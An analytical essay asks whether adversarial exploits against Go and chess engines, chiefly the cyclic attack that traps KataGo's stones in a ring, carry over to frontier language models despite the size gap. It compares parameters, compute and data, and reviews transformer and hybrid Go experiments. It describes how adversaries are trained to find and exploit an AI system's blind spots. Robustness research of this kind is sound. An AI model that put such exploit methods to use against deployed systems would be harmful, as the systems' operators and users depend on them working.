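# Network size as a reason to doubt that failures of Go and chess engines carry over to frontier language models

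## The size objection and the terms needed to weigh it

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to enclose more territory than the other. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it. The rules are short, but the game has roughly 10^172 possible positions, and for decades no computer program could beat a strong professional. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, defeated the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its successors are much stronger.

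In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in more than 97 per cent of games, even though their program loses to human amateurs. They warned that AI systems in general can perform far above human level on average and still fail badly when someone searches for their weaknesses. People disagree about whether this warning applies to the large language models behind today's AI assistants. One reply is that the networks in Go programs are thousands of times smaller than the largest language models, so their failures may be due to their small size.

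### How a Go engine works, and how it fails

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple non-linear step between layers. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its parameters, and a network's size is usually measured by how many it has. Training adjusts the parameters over millions of examples to bring the output closer to the desired one. A language model takes text as input and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Some large language models use only a portion of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. For these models, the number of active parameters is the fairer figure to compare with the size of a Go network.

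A game engine here means a neural network combined with a search over future moves. KataGo's network takes in a board position and has two main outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning from that position. The engine uses both to build a tree of possible continuations. In each step, called a visit, it follows promising moves down the tree, adds one new position, runs the network on it, and uses the result to update the estimates for the moves that led there. More visits mean more computation per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search, KataGo is about as good as one of Europe's hundred best players. Tseng, McLean and colleagues, who tested several ways of defending KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits a move.

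KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training pulls the policy output towards the moves the search ranked highest and the value output towards the result of the game. The next round of search then starts from a better network. Positions that rarely come up in these games have little effect on what the network learns.

The victim is the system under attack, and the adversary is the player or program trained or run to make it fail. Wang and colleagues kept the victim fixed and had their adversary play against it repeatedly, training only on the adversary's own moves. They could feed any position to the victim's network and see the output, but they did not use its parameters. To distinguish an exploit from good play, they looked for a rock-paper-scissors pattern in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats strong humans, and ordinary humans beat the adversary.

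The cyclic attack has proved the hardest exploit to remove. The adversary draws the engine into surrounding a small group of the adversary's stones until the engine's stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties. The engine could still rescue the stones for much of this time, but its value output typically stands above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture, so its search does not lead it to save them. Losing so many stones decides the game. People can learn the trick from game records. One of Wang's co-authors used it to beat a KataGo bot even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage between human players.

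The obvious fix is adversarial training, in which a model trains on examples made to fool it. KataGo's developer, David Wu, introduced it in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions where a cyclic attack is already under way. The resulting networks resist the original adversary well but still lose to new adversaries that researchers train against them.

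### The objection and its premises

The comparison of sizes came up in August 2026, in an online forum discussion of an exhibition match between KataGo and the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo. Lantz's *Go Lives* reports that Shin, playing with a two-stone handicap, lost the first game and won the next two. Lantz considers two stones a slight advantage, worth about one extra move, but some forum participants thought it substantial at that level. One participant had believed KataGo to be far beyond any human and was puzzled by the result, especially because Shin did not seem to have used an adversarial trick. Another replied that KataGo's largest networks take up less than a gigabyte, whereas the largest language models of 2026 probably have, at a guess, about a trillion active parameters. Given that difference, this commenter called KataGo's strength "a miracle of narrow AI".

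That remark concerns only playing strength. A commenter in a 2023 discussion of the cyclic attack had already extended the point to exploits, guessing that Go and chess engines might be "3 orders of magnitude too small" to lose most of their adversarial weaknesses. The commenter drew on theoretical work according to which a network needs far more parameters to fit its data robustly than to fit it at all, and assumed that Go is about as hard as recognising objects in photographs. They offered the figure only as a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it deserves no more weight than that.

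Spelled out, the size objection runs as follows.

1. The networks in game engines have thousands of times fewer parameters than a frontier language model uses for a single token.
2. The exploits come from wrong outputs of the network on certain positions, and a much larger network would get those positions right.
3. Extra parameters protect a language model in the way they would protect a Go engine.
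4. So the failures of game engines are poor evidence about frontier language models.

The first premise can be checked by counting parameters. The second is an empirical claim about Go, and researchers can test it by building larger Go networks. The third is easy to overlook. A language model has many more parameters than KataGo, but it also has to use them for a much larger task. If size relative to the task is what matters, a trillion parameters might be fewer for all of written language than KataGo's are for one board game.

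Several people hold that Go needs few parameters. In the August 2026 exchange, one participant found the size gap not very surprising and pointed to weather forecasting, where networks with about a hundred million parameters can outperform the best physics-based models. Others had argued earlier, and more strongly, that the rules of Go are so simple that a network stops gaining from size very early. The low price of building an engine fits this view. In an interview with Patel, *Eric Jang*, the researcher Eric Jang estimates that a few thousand dollars of rented computation can reproduce what once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars.

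If Go and chess networks are already as large as their tasks require, the size objection gets weaker, because their failures are not due to being small. A defender of the objection can answer that playing well on average takes few parameters, while playing without exploitable weaknesses takes many more. This answer has some merit. The rules of Go are simple enough for a program of a few lines to apply perfectly, but their consequences are harder to work out, and a small network may be unable to count the liberties of a group that winds across the whole board.

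The size objection counts the network's parameters but leaves out search, in which an engine runs the network hundreds or thousands of times before each move. Wang and colleagues' adversary still won most of its games against KataGo even when KataGo used ten million visits a move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

### Capacity, learning and trend

The second premise can mean three different things, and they make different predictions.

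On the capacity reading, a network below some size cannot represent the general rule. Wu's explanation of the cyclic attack shows how this might happen. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. Such a network can count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone, which works if the group is shaped like a line or a branching tree. In a ring, the totals can keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times and the group appears safe. A correct method would have to track which part of the ring each total came from, which takes up more of the network. Tseng and colleagues tested whether the convolutional design was to blame by training an engine that used a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly. The cyclic attack worked on that engine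 too, though they left open the possibility that a much deeper transformer would be immune.

The capacity reading predicts a size threshold below which training on ring positions cannot make a network withstand new variants, and above which the whole family of failures disappears. A single network of KataGo's present size that withstood freshly trained adversaries would refute this reading, because it would prove that a network of that size can hold the rule. Failure in a larger network is weaker evidence, since a defender can always place the threshold higher. The 2023 guess of three orders of magnitude more parameters would put the threshold at around a hundred billion, and a Go engine of that size would be very expensive to train and run.

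On the learning reading, a small network could represent the rule, but its training fails to teach it. Wu has estimated that large rings matter in fewer than one in a thousand natural games, so training does little to make a network devote parameters to them. A larger network might learn the general rule from those few examples, while a smaller one learns only the particular shapes it saw. If so, the same amount of adversarial training should help a larger network more, and a small network should catch up given enough additional examples. Making a network larger should help little if its training includes no ring positions.

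To test this, researchers would train networks of several sizes on the same number of ring positions and then try them on ring shapes that none had seen. The learning reading would gain support if the larger networks handled more of these shapes, and lose support if all sizes generalised equally badly. Existing results from one size do not settle the question. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence in which 18 per cent of the victim's training games were against the latest adversary, a far larger share than Wu's, and a new adversary still beat the final network. A great many examples were not enough for that network, but someone who holds the learning reading would want to see the same nine rounds on a network a hundred times larger.

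People who hold the trend reading extrapolate that failures will shrink steadily as networks grow, and make no claim about mechanism. As an invented example, suppose an attack wins 80 per cent of games and every tenfold increase in parameters halves the win rate. A network a thousand times larger then loses 10 per cent of games. If halving the win rate takes a thousandfold increase, the same network loses 40 per cent. The conclusion depends on the slope, and estimating a slope takes at least three or four network sizes, with the training recipe and the attacker's effort held constant. Successive releases of an engine are a poor substitute because newer networks usually differ in training as well as size. The attacks also need to be fresh, because Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack is easy. A falling win rate for last year's adversary may only reflect that the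 network was trained against it. If the win rate of fresh attacks stayed flat as networks grew, that would refute the trend reading for that kind of system, while a steady fall would support it for the range of sizes tested.

### A costlier attack and the end of exploitability

All three readings are about whether failures go away. Much of the evidence on size is instead about attack compute, the amount of computation an attacker uses to reach a given success or win rate. Attack compute can rise even if the failures remain. In the invented figures below, it is the number of GPU-days needed to win 90 per cent of games, where a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor.

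| | Training the victim | Attack cost | Attack cost as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small engine | 1,000 GPU-days | 100 GPU-days | 10% |
| Large engine, case A | 100,000 GPU-days | 5,000 GPU-days | 5% |
| Large engine, case B | 100,000 GPU-days | 150,000 GPU-days | 150% |

In both cases, the large engine takes more compute to attack than the small one. In case A, the compute needed for the attack has risen fiftyfold, but it is a smaller share of the compute used to build the engine, and an attacker with 5,000 GPU-days wins nine times out of ten. In case B, the attack takes more compute than building the engine did, so the attacker might as well use that compute to train a stronger player and win honestly. A system is exploitable if an attack succeeds reliably with far less compute than it took to build the system, so only the large engine in case B has stopped being exploitable.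 A researcher who tested both large engines with 1,000 GPU-days might see the attack fail each time and be unable to tell the cases apart.

Game theorists define "exploitability" more strictly, as how much the best possible opponent gains over the result of perfect play. No computer can play Go perfectly, so every Go engine is exploitable in that sense, and the looser meaning is more useful here. Tseng and colleagues distinguish several kinds of robustness. An engine is human-robust if nobody can lead it into game-losing blunders that a human would not make. It has high training-compute robustness if training an adversary to beat it takes a lot of computation, and high inference-compute robustness if extra search during play overcomes its weaknesses efficiently. An engine can gain much training-compute robustness and still make blunders that no human would.

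An attacker also needs to find an exploit only once. Wang and colleagues trained their cyclic adversary with about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and a person could then carry out the attack from memory, without a computer.

They also noticed that an adversarially trained KataGo took more computation per point of win rate to beat than an untreated one, and thought it plausible that much more such training would make the engine "computationally infeasible to exploit", which would be case B. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tested heavier defences and found that attacks took still more computation but succeeded every time, often using a small fraction of the victim's training computation. That is much closer to case A. Neither team set out to vary the size of the network. They measured how much computation adversarial training adds to an attack, and separate experiments are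 needed to measure how much a thousand times more parameters would add.

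## How large the engines and the language models are

Most of the figures on the size of Go engines are public. KataGo's developers name each network after its shape. For example, b40c256 has 40 blocks, each a short stack of layers, and 256 channels, so it stores 256 numbers for every point on the board. Tseng and colleagues list six networks, from b6c96 with 1.0 million parameters to b40c256 with 46.6 million. The largest was the first one that Wang and colleagues attacked. A later design, b18c384nbt, became KataGo's strongest network by the end of 2023 with only 26.4 million parameters, so a larger KataGo network is not always stronger.

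The adversaries are smaller still. All those the two teams trained are b6c96 networks, with a million parameters each, and one learned to beat a network with 47 times as many.

### Parameter counts

KataGo's networks have grown since then. KataGo's *About This Run* mentions a b28 network from 2024 and a very large one called b40c768nbt, which began generating training games in April 2026. The names give the number of blocks and channels, so the parameters can be roughly counted. A standard KataGo layer combines each point with its eight neighbours, which takes nine weights for every pair of input and output channels, and a standard block has two such layers. For b40c256 that makes 40 × 2 × 9 × 256², or 47.2 million parameters, about 1 per cent above the true figure. The "nbt" blocks have a different internal layout, but their parameters should also grow with the number of blocks times the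 square of the number of channels. Scaling up from b18c384nbt gives about 73 million parameters for b28c512nbt and 235 million for b40c768nbt. At four bytes per parameter, the larger network would take up 0.94 gigabytes, consistent with the forum remark that KataGo's biggest networks take up less than a gigabyte.

In 2026 KataGo also moved to transformers, and its top-rated network is now tf3-b11c768. An ordinary transformer with 11 layers and a width of 768 would have about 78 million parameters. This one has more if each of its blocks contains several layers.

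Chess networks are of similar size. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like KataGo, learns by self-play. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examines a Leela network with 15 transformer layers and 109 million parameters, and compares it to GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A newer Leela network, BT4, also has 15 layers, with a width of 1,024 according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). It would have about 190 million parameters if its other proportions are the usual ones. The strongest network of Leela Zero, which plays Go, has 47 million parameters, according to *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*.

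Stockfish, a chess engine whose version 18 came out in 2026, is harder to compare by size. Its programmers designed its network to run on ordinary processors. By a rough estimate the network has a hundred million parameters, but most of them are in a large table of piece placements, and any one position uses only a small share of the table's rows. The network therefore does far less computation per position than its parameter count suggests.

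Some developers of open frontier language models publish the models' sizes. Mistral reports that Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their flagship models, so any figure for those is a guess.

| Network | Parameters | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo b6c96 | 1.0 million | published |
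| KataGo b10c128 | 3.0 million | published |
| KataGo b15c192 | 9.9 million | published |
| KataGo b20c256 | 23.4 million | published |
| KataGo b18c384nbt | 26.4 million | published |
| KataGo b40c256 | 46.6 million | published |
| Leela Zero (Go) | 47 million | published |
| KataGo b28c512nbt | about 73 million | estimate from its shape |
| Stockfish (chess) | about 100 million | rough estimate |
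| Leela Chess Zero, 15 layers | 109 million | published |
| GPT-2 small (language, 2019) | 117 million | published |
| Leela Chess Zero BT4 | about 190 million | estimate from its shape |
| KataGo b40c768nbt | about 235 million | estimate from its shape |
| Mistral Large 4 (language) | 1.05 trillion, 49 billion active | published |
| Largest closed language models | 10 trillion, 1 trillion active | guess by a forum participant |

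Mistral Large 4 has about 22,500 times as many parameters as the KataGo network in the first attack, by Wang's team. Counting only its active parameters, it is about 1,050 times as large as that network and about 210 times as large as b40c768nbt, the largest KataGo network. "Thousands of times" therefore overstates the gap in published active parameters. It holds if the guess of a trillion active parameters for the largest closed models is right, which would make them about 4,300 times as large as b40c768nbt and 21,000 times as large as the network Wang's team attacked.

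Parameter counts also show little about how well a network uses its parameters. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) compares BT4, a transformer, with T78, the project's strongest convolutional network. Without search, BT4 is nearly 300 Elo points stronger, which means it would score about 85 per cent against T78, and it has fewer parameters and needs less computation. The developers attribute the difference to the number of steps a convolutional network needs to carry information across the chessboard, which is at least seven from one corner to the opposite one.

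### Computation for one move

A convolutional network reuses its weights at every point on the board, so it performs far more operations than it has weights. b40c256 applies 46.6 million weights at 361 points, which takes about 17 billion operations per position, counting a multiplication and the addition that follows as one operation. A language model uses each active parameter about once per token, so Mistral Large 4 performs about 49 billion operations per token. Mistral Large 4 has about a thousand times as many active parameters as b40c256 has weights, but it performs only about three times as many operations per token as b40c256 does per position.

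To account for search, the table multiplies the 17 billion operations by the number of visits per move and converts the result into tokens from a model with 49 billion active parameters.

| Visits per move | Operations per move | Equivalent in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 22 |
| 4,096 | 6.9 × 10^13 | 1,400 |
| 10 million | 1.7 × 10^17 | 3.4 million |

These figures assume that each visit requires one run of the network, though an engine can sometimes reuse a stored result. They leave out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer exchanges information between tokens, and that part grows with the length of the text. The number of weights is also only a rough guide to running time. Tseng and colleagues report that b18c384nbt takes about as long to run as b40c256, although it has little more than half the parameters. An error of a factor of two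 or three in either direction would not change the overall comparison.

At 4,096 visits, KataGo uses about as much computation on one move as the language model uses to write a thousand words. Language models that reason at length before answering often write more than that. But at ten million visits, KataGo uses the equivalent of 3.4 million tokens on a single move. The adversary of Wang and colleagues still won 72 per cent of its games at that setting, down from 97 per cent at 4,096 visits. If the size objection were about how much computation goes into a decision, this result would count heavily against it.

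A defender can fairly reply that a longer search only runs the same network more often, including on rings, which it evaluates badly. The objection then depends mainly on the network and what it learned in training.

### Computation and data in training

Tseng and colleagues estimate that the b40c256 network took 21,681 V100 GPU-days to train. The V100 is a data-centre processor that Nvidia introduced in 2017. They started with KataGo's run up to June 2020, which took 6,730 GPU-days and produced 1.23 billion training positions. Late in that run, a million positions took about 7.2 GPU-days. The public run that followed searched more deeply before each move, so they raised this figure by a quarter, to about 9 GPU-days per million. At that rate, the remaining 1.67 billion positions would take 14,951 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues had estimated the total at just over 15,000 GPU-days, without allowing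 for the deeper search.

KataGo began with much less compute. David Wu's paper *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes a first main run of 19 days on an average of 26 or 27 V100s, about 500 GPU-days. By May 2024 the cumulative total had reached 41,511 GPU-days.

To compare KataGo's training with a language model's, we can convert GPU-days into operations. A V100 GPU can do at most about 1.2 × 10^14 low-precision operations a second, counting multiplications and additions separately, as is usual for training. If KataGo's GPUs ran at half that speed, which is an assumption, its 21,681 GPU-days come to about 10^23 operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, an open language model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, which is about 400 times as many as KataGo. The research group Epoch AI has estimated about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, which is about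 5,000 times as many as KataGo. The ratio may be higher for the largest models of 2026.

Most of KataGo's computation went into playing the games it learned from, and only around 1 per cent went into adjusting the network. The b40c256 network went through about 11.8 billion training steps, each of which processes one position. Each step takes about three times as much computation as evaluating a position, because it also involves working backwards through the network's layers to calculate how each parameter should change. The steps total about 1.2 × 10^21 operations. Llama's figure consists entirely of such steps, so Llama used about 32,000 times as much computation for learning as the KataGo network did. This ratio supports the objection better than the figure its defenders usually cite.

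The comparison is very different for training data per parameter, where engines and language models overlap. KataGo's b40c256 network had 2.9 billion training positions for its 46.6 million parameters, or about 62 each. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with about 14 billion parameters, trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, or about 1,300 per parameter, roughly twenty times as many. But Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or only 39 per parameter, fewer than the KataGo network had. KataGo's ratio also varied, from about 10 at the end of the 2019 run to about 164 for the b18c384nbt network of May 2024.

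The comparison is also loose because each token gives a language model only one thing to predict, the next word or part of a word, while each position gives KataGo several, including the search's preferences among all the legal moves, the winner of the game and who will own each point on the board at the end. However, KataGo's positions are less varied than one would expect from their number. The public run has produced 5.4 billion of them from 106 million games, about 51 per game, and positions from the same game resemble one another. KataGo also trains only on a moving window of recent data. For b40c256, that window held about 68 million positions at the end, or one and a half per parameter, and the network trained on each position about four times on average.

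A network can have plenty of training data on average but little on the shapes an attacker will choose, such as the large rings in the cyclic attack. At 51 positions per game, 2.9 billion positions come from about 57 million games. If large rings matter in fewer than one natural game in a thousand, as Wu estimates, the network's training included fewer than about 57,000 games in which they did.

### Which gap each reading depends on

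The engines and the language models differ by factors of hundreds to tens of thousands in total parameters and training computation. They differ far less in computation per move and show no consistent difference in data per parameter. The three readings of the objection depend on different measures.

The capacity reading depends on the number of parameters relative to the task. The 2023 guess implies a threshold of a hundred billion parameters for Go alone, and Mistral Large 4 uses about half that many for each token. Anyone who accepts the guess has reason to doubt that a frontier language model is above its own threshold.

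Depth matters too, but mainly in the smallest networks. In KataGo's *Extra Networks*, the developers warn that a network with six blocks has too few layers to perceive the whole board at once and may be unusually weak in fights involving very large groups. Six standard blocks contain 12 layers that each pass information one point further, while the board is 18 steps across. KataGo also pools information from the whole board, but this does not carry the details of a particular group. The b40c256 network has 80 such layers, more than enough to cross the board, and the cyclic attack still beat it. So the smallest networks are handicapped by their size, but this handicap ends well below the sizes that researchers have attacked. Counting a ring's liberties correctly may still be hard for larger networks, and nobody knows how many parameters it takes.

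If the argument from size is about what networks learn, the relevant quantities are the amount of training data and, above all, how much of it shows the failure. The large gap in parameters does little to support this version of the argument, because Llama 3.1 405B had less training data per parameter than KataGo. Counts of parameters or data also cannot settle whether larger networks generalise better from the same few examples.

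Extending a trend from KataGo to language models depends on the ratio of their sizes, measured here in tenfold steps. KataGo's b40c768nbt network is about 2.4 steps larger than its smallest listed network. The active parameters of Mistral Large 4 are another 2.3 steps up, and a guessed trillion active parameters would be about 3.6 steps above b40c768nbt. Even if researchers attacked KataGo at every size and found a clear trend, they would have to extend it about as far again to reach Mistral Large 4, and also assume that it carries over from a board game to language.

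## A transformer Go engine grown from 8 to 29 million parameters

Tseng and colleagues ran the closest thing to a comparison of network sizes in Go, although their aim was to test whether convolution makes Go engines vulnerable to the cyclic attack. They trained a transformer engine, two years before KataGo's developers adopted transformers. They started with a network of 8.0 million parameters, because a small network generates games quickly. When its progress slowed, they replaced it with one of 15.1 million, and they finished with one of 29.2 million. They also tested saved copies of the network against two adversaries, so their results show how its vulnerability changed as it grew.

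### Why convolution came under suspicion

The cyclic attack works on at least six engines from different teams: KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. A common cause is more likely than a separate reason for each engine to misjudge rings. Golaxy and FineArt are closed programs, but as far as outsiders can tell, all six use convolutional networks and learned by self-play like AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo.

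Convolution seemed the likely cause because, in Wu's explanation, the network miscounts liberties as it passes running totals between neighbouring points around a ring of stones.

A transformer has no such relay, because attention passes information directly between any two parts of the board. Tseng and colleagues used a vision transformer, a design for images that cuts a picture into small patches and treats each patch as a token. They added a margin to make the board 20 by 20 and divided it into 100 patches of two points by two, each represented by 384 numbers. They kept KataGo's inputs and output layers, so the network differs from KataGo's only in the layers between them.

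If convolution were the cause, this engine should have handled rings much better than KataGo does.

### Three sizes in one training run

The three networks differ only in depth, with 4, 8 and 16 layers. Each extra layer adds about 1.8 million parameters. At each switch to a larger network, Tseng and colleagues first trained it on games its smaller predecessors had played, a stage they call pre-training, and then had it play against itself. They measured strength at 256 visits a move.

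| Network | Parameters | Gain over the previous network after pre-training | Further gain from its own self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 8.0 million | starting point | |
| 8 layers | 15.1 million | 175 Elo | 264 Elo |
| 16 layers | 29.2 million | 286 Elo | 18 Elo |

The gains add up to 743 Elo points, enough for the last network to score about 99 per cent against the first. More than half of that, 461 points, came when training switched to a larger network, before that network had played any games of its own. Pre-training took only 2 GPU-days for the 8-layer network and 22 for the 16-layer one. So in this case, increasing the network's size quickly made it stronger.

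There was also too little data for the last switch. The 16-layer network had 139 million positions to pre-train on, fewer than five per parameter, against about 62 per parameter for KataGo's b40c256 over its whole training. Partway through, it began to overfit: its predictions of the winner improved on positions it had trained on but got worse on others, and it played more weakly. Tseng and colleagues dealt with this by training it on a wider window of games.

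The whole run took 1,247 GPU-days because the network ran in a slower number format than it needed to. By the paper's estimate, an efficient set-up would have taken 563 GPU-days, about a fortieth of what b40c256 took. The resulting engine is strong but needs a lot of search. At 32,768 visits a move, its estimated rating is just below the highest any human has reached. It passes that rating at 65,536 visits, while KataGo's networks pass it at 64 visits.

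At 65,536 visits the engine won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other to Ryan Li, who opened with the "Flying Dagger", a difficult corner sequence. Early KataGo networks had the same weakness until KataGo's developers added positions from the sequence to the training games by hand. The transformer's training contained no such positions. Li agreed to avoid the opening in a rematch, and the engine won.

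As a control, Tseng and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 10 blocks and 3.0 million parameters under similar settings for 121 GPU-days. It learned faster than the 4-layer transformer and ended up about as strong as the 8-layer one, which has five times as many parameters. A copy of the largest transformer that trained on games by KataGo's stronger networks was an estimated 277 Elo points stronger than the self-taught one, so the self-taught engine was limited more by its training than by its size.

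### Stronger networks lost more often

Wang and colleagues' original adversary was trained only against convolutional KataGo. Without further training, it won 2.5 per cent of its games against the 16-layer transformer at 512 visits. That share is small, but the adversary loses to human amateurs, so it can hardly have won by playing good Go.

Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary by continuing its training, this time against the transformer. They began with the transformer at one visit a move and raised the number in steps to 2,048. The fine-tuned adversary won 78 per cent of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, 32 times the most it had faced in training.

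The team's project page, *Vision transformer*, includes a typical game. The adversary had set up a group in the centre by move 49, and the engine had closed a ring around it by move 248. The engine captured the group inside, which is the correct defence, but the adversary set up another group in the same space. By move 283 the engine could no longer save its ring, and it lost the stones at move 335.

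Fine-tuning the adversary for this attack took 409 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters of what the transformer itself had taken to train. Including the original adversary's training, the total is almost five times the transformer's, mostly because the transformer had so little training. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, also beat the engine by hand at 65,536 visits and found this the easiest of the attacks he reproduced. The engine is therefore exploitable by a person using a memorised trick, regardless of how much computation it took to train the adversary.

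Both adversaries could beat the transformer from early in its training, and their win rates showed no sign of a lasting decline as the network grew. Vulnerability dropped at each switch to a larger network, then rose again quickly during pre-training. These drops are not evidence of robustness, because each new network started from random weights. The attack probably depends on the opponent surrounding the bait sensibly, which a network with random weights does not play well enough to do. Each larger network then acquired the weakness by training on its predecessors' ordinary games.

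Tseng and colleagues found that with more training, the networks became both stronger at Go and more vulnerable to the original adversary. On the trend reading, failures should shrink as networks grow, but they did not shrink across these three sizes.

This is weaker evidence against the trend reading than it may look. The larger networks also had more training and more visits per move in their self-play games. Only the 16-layer network faced an adversary trained specifically against it, so the figures for the smaller networks measure how well attacks on other engines transfer to them. An adversary trained against the 4-layer network might have beaten it far more often. The curve could also rise just because the networks come to play more like KataGo, which might make them easier to beat for an adversary trained on KataGo.

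The range of sizes is also narrow, from 8.0 to 29.2 million parameters, a factor of 3.7. Mistral Large 4 has more than 1,000 times as many active parameters as the largest of these networks.

The convolutional control also became vulnerable early and stayed vulnerable. The adversary fine-tuned on the transformer beat the control easily too, so it was not exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. However, the control became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. Tseng and colleagues take this as a hint that transformers are marginally more robust at a given strength. But at a given strength the transformer also has several times as many parameters, so a defender of the size objection could credit the small advantage to size. The experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of architecture.

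### The argument from small boards

Tseng and colleagues' transformer has only sixteen layers, and they consider the objection that it may have been too shallow to work out the state of a large ring. They respond with games on smaller boards. If lack of depth were the problem, the transformer should do better on these boards, and should at least outperform the convolutional networks there.

The fine-tuned adversary still often beat the transformer on a 13 by 13 board, which has 169 points compared with 361 on the full board. Wang and colleagues' adversary had beaten convolutional KataGo on boards as small as 12 by 12, so the transformer was barely more robust.

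Tseng and colleagues then built a ring by hand on an 11 by 11 board, in a position that Black is winning. At 512 visits the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 per cent over ten trials. When they changed a single stone so that the ring no longer closed, the engine judged the position correctly and gave White 1.7 per cent. More search helped on this board, and at 2,048 visits the estimate for the closed ring fell to 6.5 per cent.

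They conclude from these results that a slightly deeper transformer would not be more robust to cyclic attacks. They do not rule out that a much deeper one, or some other architecture, would solve the problem.

This is a good argument against the idea that the network cannot carry information far enough across the board. It is weaker against the version of the capacity reading that Wu's explanation supports, in which the difficulty is the loop itself, because loops also occur on small boards. A network would fail at every board size, as this one did, if it were too small to represent the rule for loops, or if it could represent the rule but had hardly any loops in its training data.

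On boards smaller than 11 by 11, the adversaries won no games with a ring or any other exploit, though they won some ordinary games on 7 by 7 and 8 by 8 boards. This does not prove that engines are safe on boards that small, because more than half of the adversaries' training games were on the full board. The best engines also play close to perfectly on an 8 by 8 board, which leaves an adversary little to exploit at any network size.

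### A hybrid network of similar size

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues at Academia Sinica in Taiwan combined convolution and attention in one network, ResTNet. Some of its blocks are ordinary convolutional ones. The others use attention and treat every point on the board as its own token, whereas Tseng's team had grouped points in fours. Convolution is meant to pick up local shapes, which attention then connects across the board.

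To find a good order for the blocks, they trained six-block networks on a 9 by 9 board, each on a million games of self-play. Each network then played 2,000 games against four small KataGo networks, with equal thinking time for both sides. In the table, R is a convolutional block and T is an attention block.

| Order of blocks | Parameters | Win rate against KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| RRRRRR | 7.1 million | 54.6% |
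| RRTRRT | 6.0 million | 60.8% |
| RTRRRT | 6.0 million | 54.4% |
| RRRRTT | 6.0 million | 51.8% |
| RRRTRT | 6.0 million | 49.1% |
| TRRRRT | 6.0 million | 43.9% |
| TTTTTT | 3.4 million | 39.9% |

Five of these networks have the same number of parameters and differ only in the order of their blocks, yet their win rates range from 43.9 to 60.8 per cent. The best of them beat the all-convolutional network, which is larger and takes about a third less time to evaluate a position. Margins of error are about two percentage points either way.

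On the full 19 by 19 board, Ju and colleagues compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with a hybrid of seven convolutional and three attention blocks. If these are as wide as the 9 by 9 networks, the first has roughly 12 million parameters and the second roughly 10 million. Both learned from a million games by strong human players on the Go server Tygem, because self-play at this board size would have taken too much computation. Against four 10-block KataGo networks, the convolutional network won 53.6 per cent of its games and the hybrid 60.9 per cent, a difference of about 50 Elo points.

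The gap on rings was much larger. Wang and colleagues had published 24 games in which their adversary trapped KataGo, and Ju and colleagues took positions from these games with a ring already on the board. Each network played every position 30 times against the original adversary, for 720 games per network. The adversary won 70.4 per cent of its games against the convolutional network and 23.9 per cent against the hybrid.

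The stated margins of error, about three points, assume that the 720 games are independent, but the games come from only 24 positions. Even if each position counted as a single game, the margins would be about 17 or 18 points either way, and the gap would still be clear.

A second test shows how incomplete the improvement is. Ju and colleagues gave each network an extra output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, from 1 for Black to −1 for White, and measured its mean squared error on the same games. The error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. Predicting 0 everywhere, which amounts to "don't know", would give an error of about 1. So the convolutional network was confidently wrong about rings, and the hybrid did no better on average than a network that always predicted 0.

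The hybrid also did better on ladders, which are zigzag chases that can run across the whole board. A player has to read a ladder to the end to know whether the chased stones escape. To test whether the networks already contained this information, Ju and colleagues froze both and trained a small additional output on each to predict the result. The predictions were right 59 per cent of the time for the convolutional network and 80 per cent for the hybrid. Half of the ladders ended in escape, so 59 per cent is not far above guessing.

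On this evidence, architecture matters more than size, at least in the range measured here. Replacing three convolutional blocks with attention cut losses from ring positions to about a third, while the parameter count probably fell a little. Tseng's transformer grew almost fourfold and its vulnerability did not decline. If a better design gets more out of each parameter, then parameter count alone is a poor guide to whether a network will fail, and the size objection as usually stated rests on that count. A bad design with enough parameters might still become as robust as a better one.

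The ResTNet result does not show that changing the architecture ends the failures, because ResTNet faced only the original adversary, which had never trained against it. The 23.9 per cent rate is therefore weak evidence of how ResTNet would fare against a new attack. Tseng's transformer used only attention between its input and output layers, and the original adversary won 2.5 per cent of its games against it. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78 per cent, although the two rates are not directly comparable because the earlier games started from an empty board.

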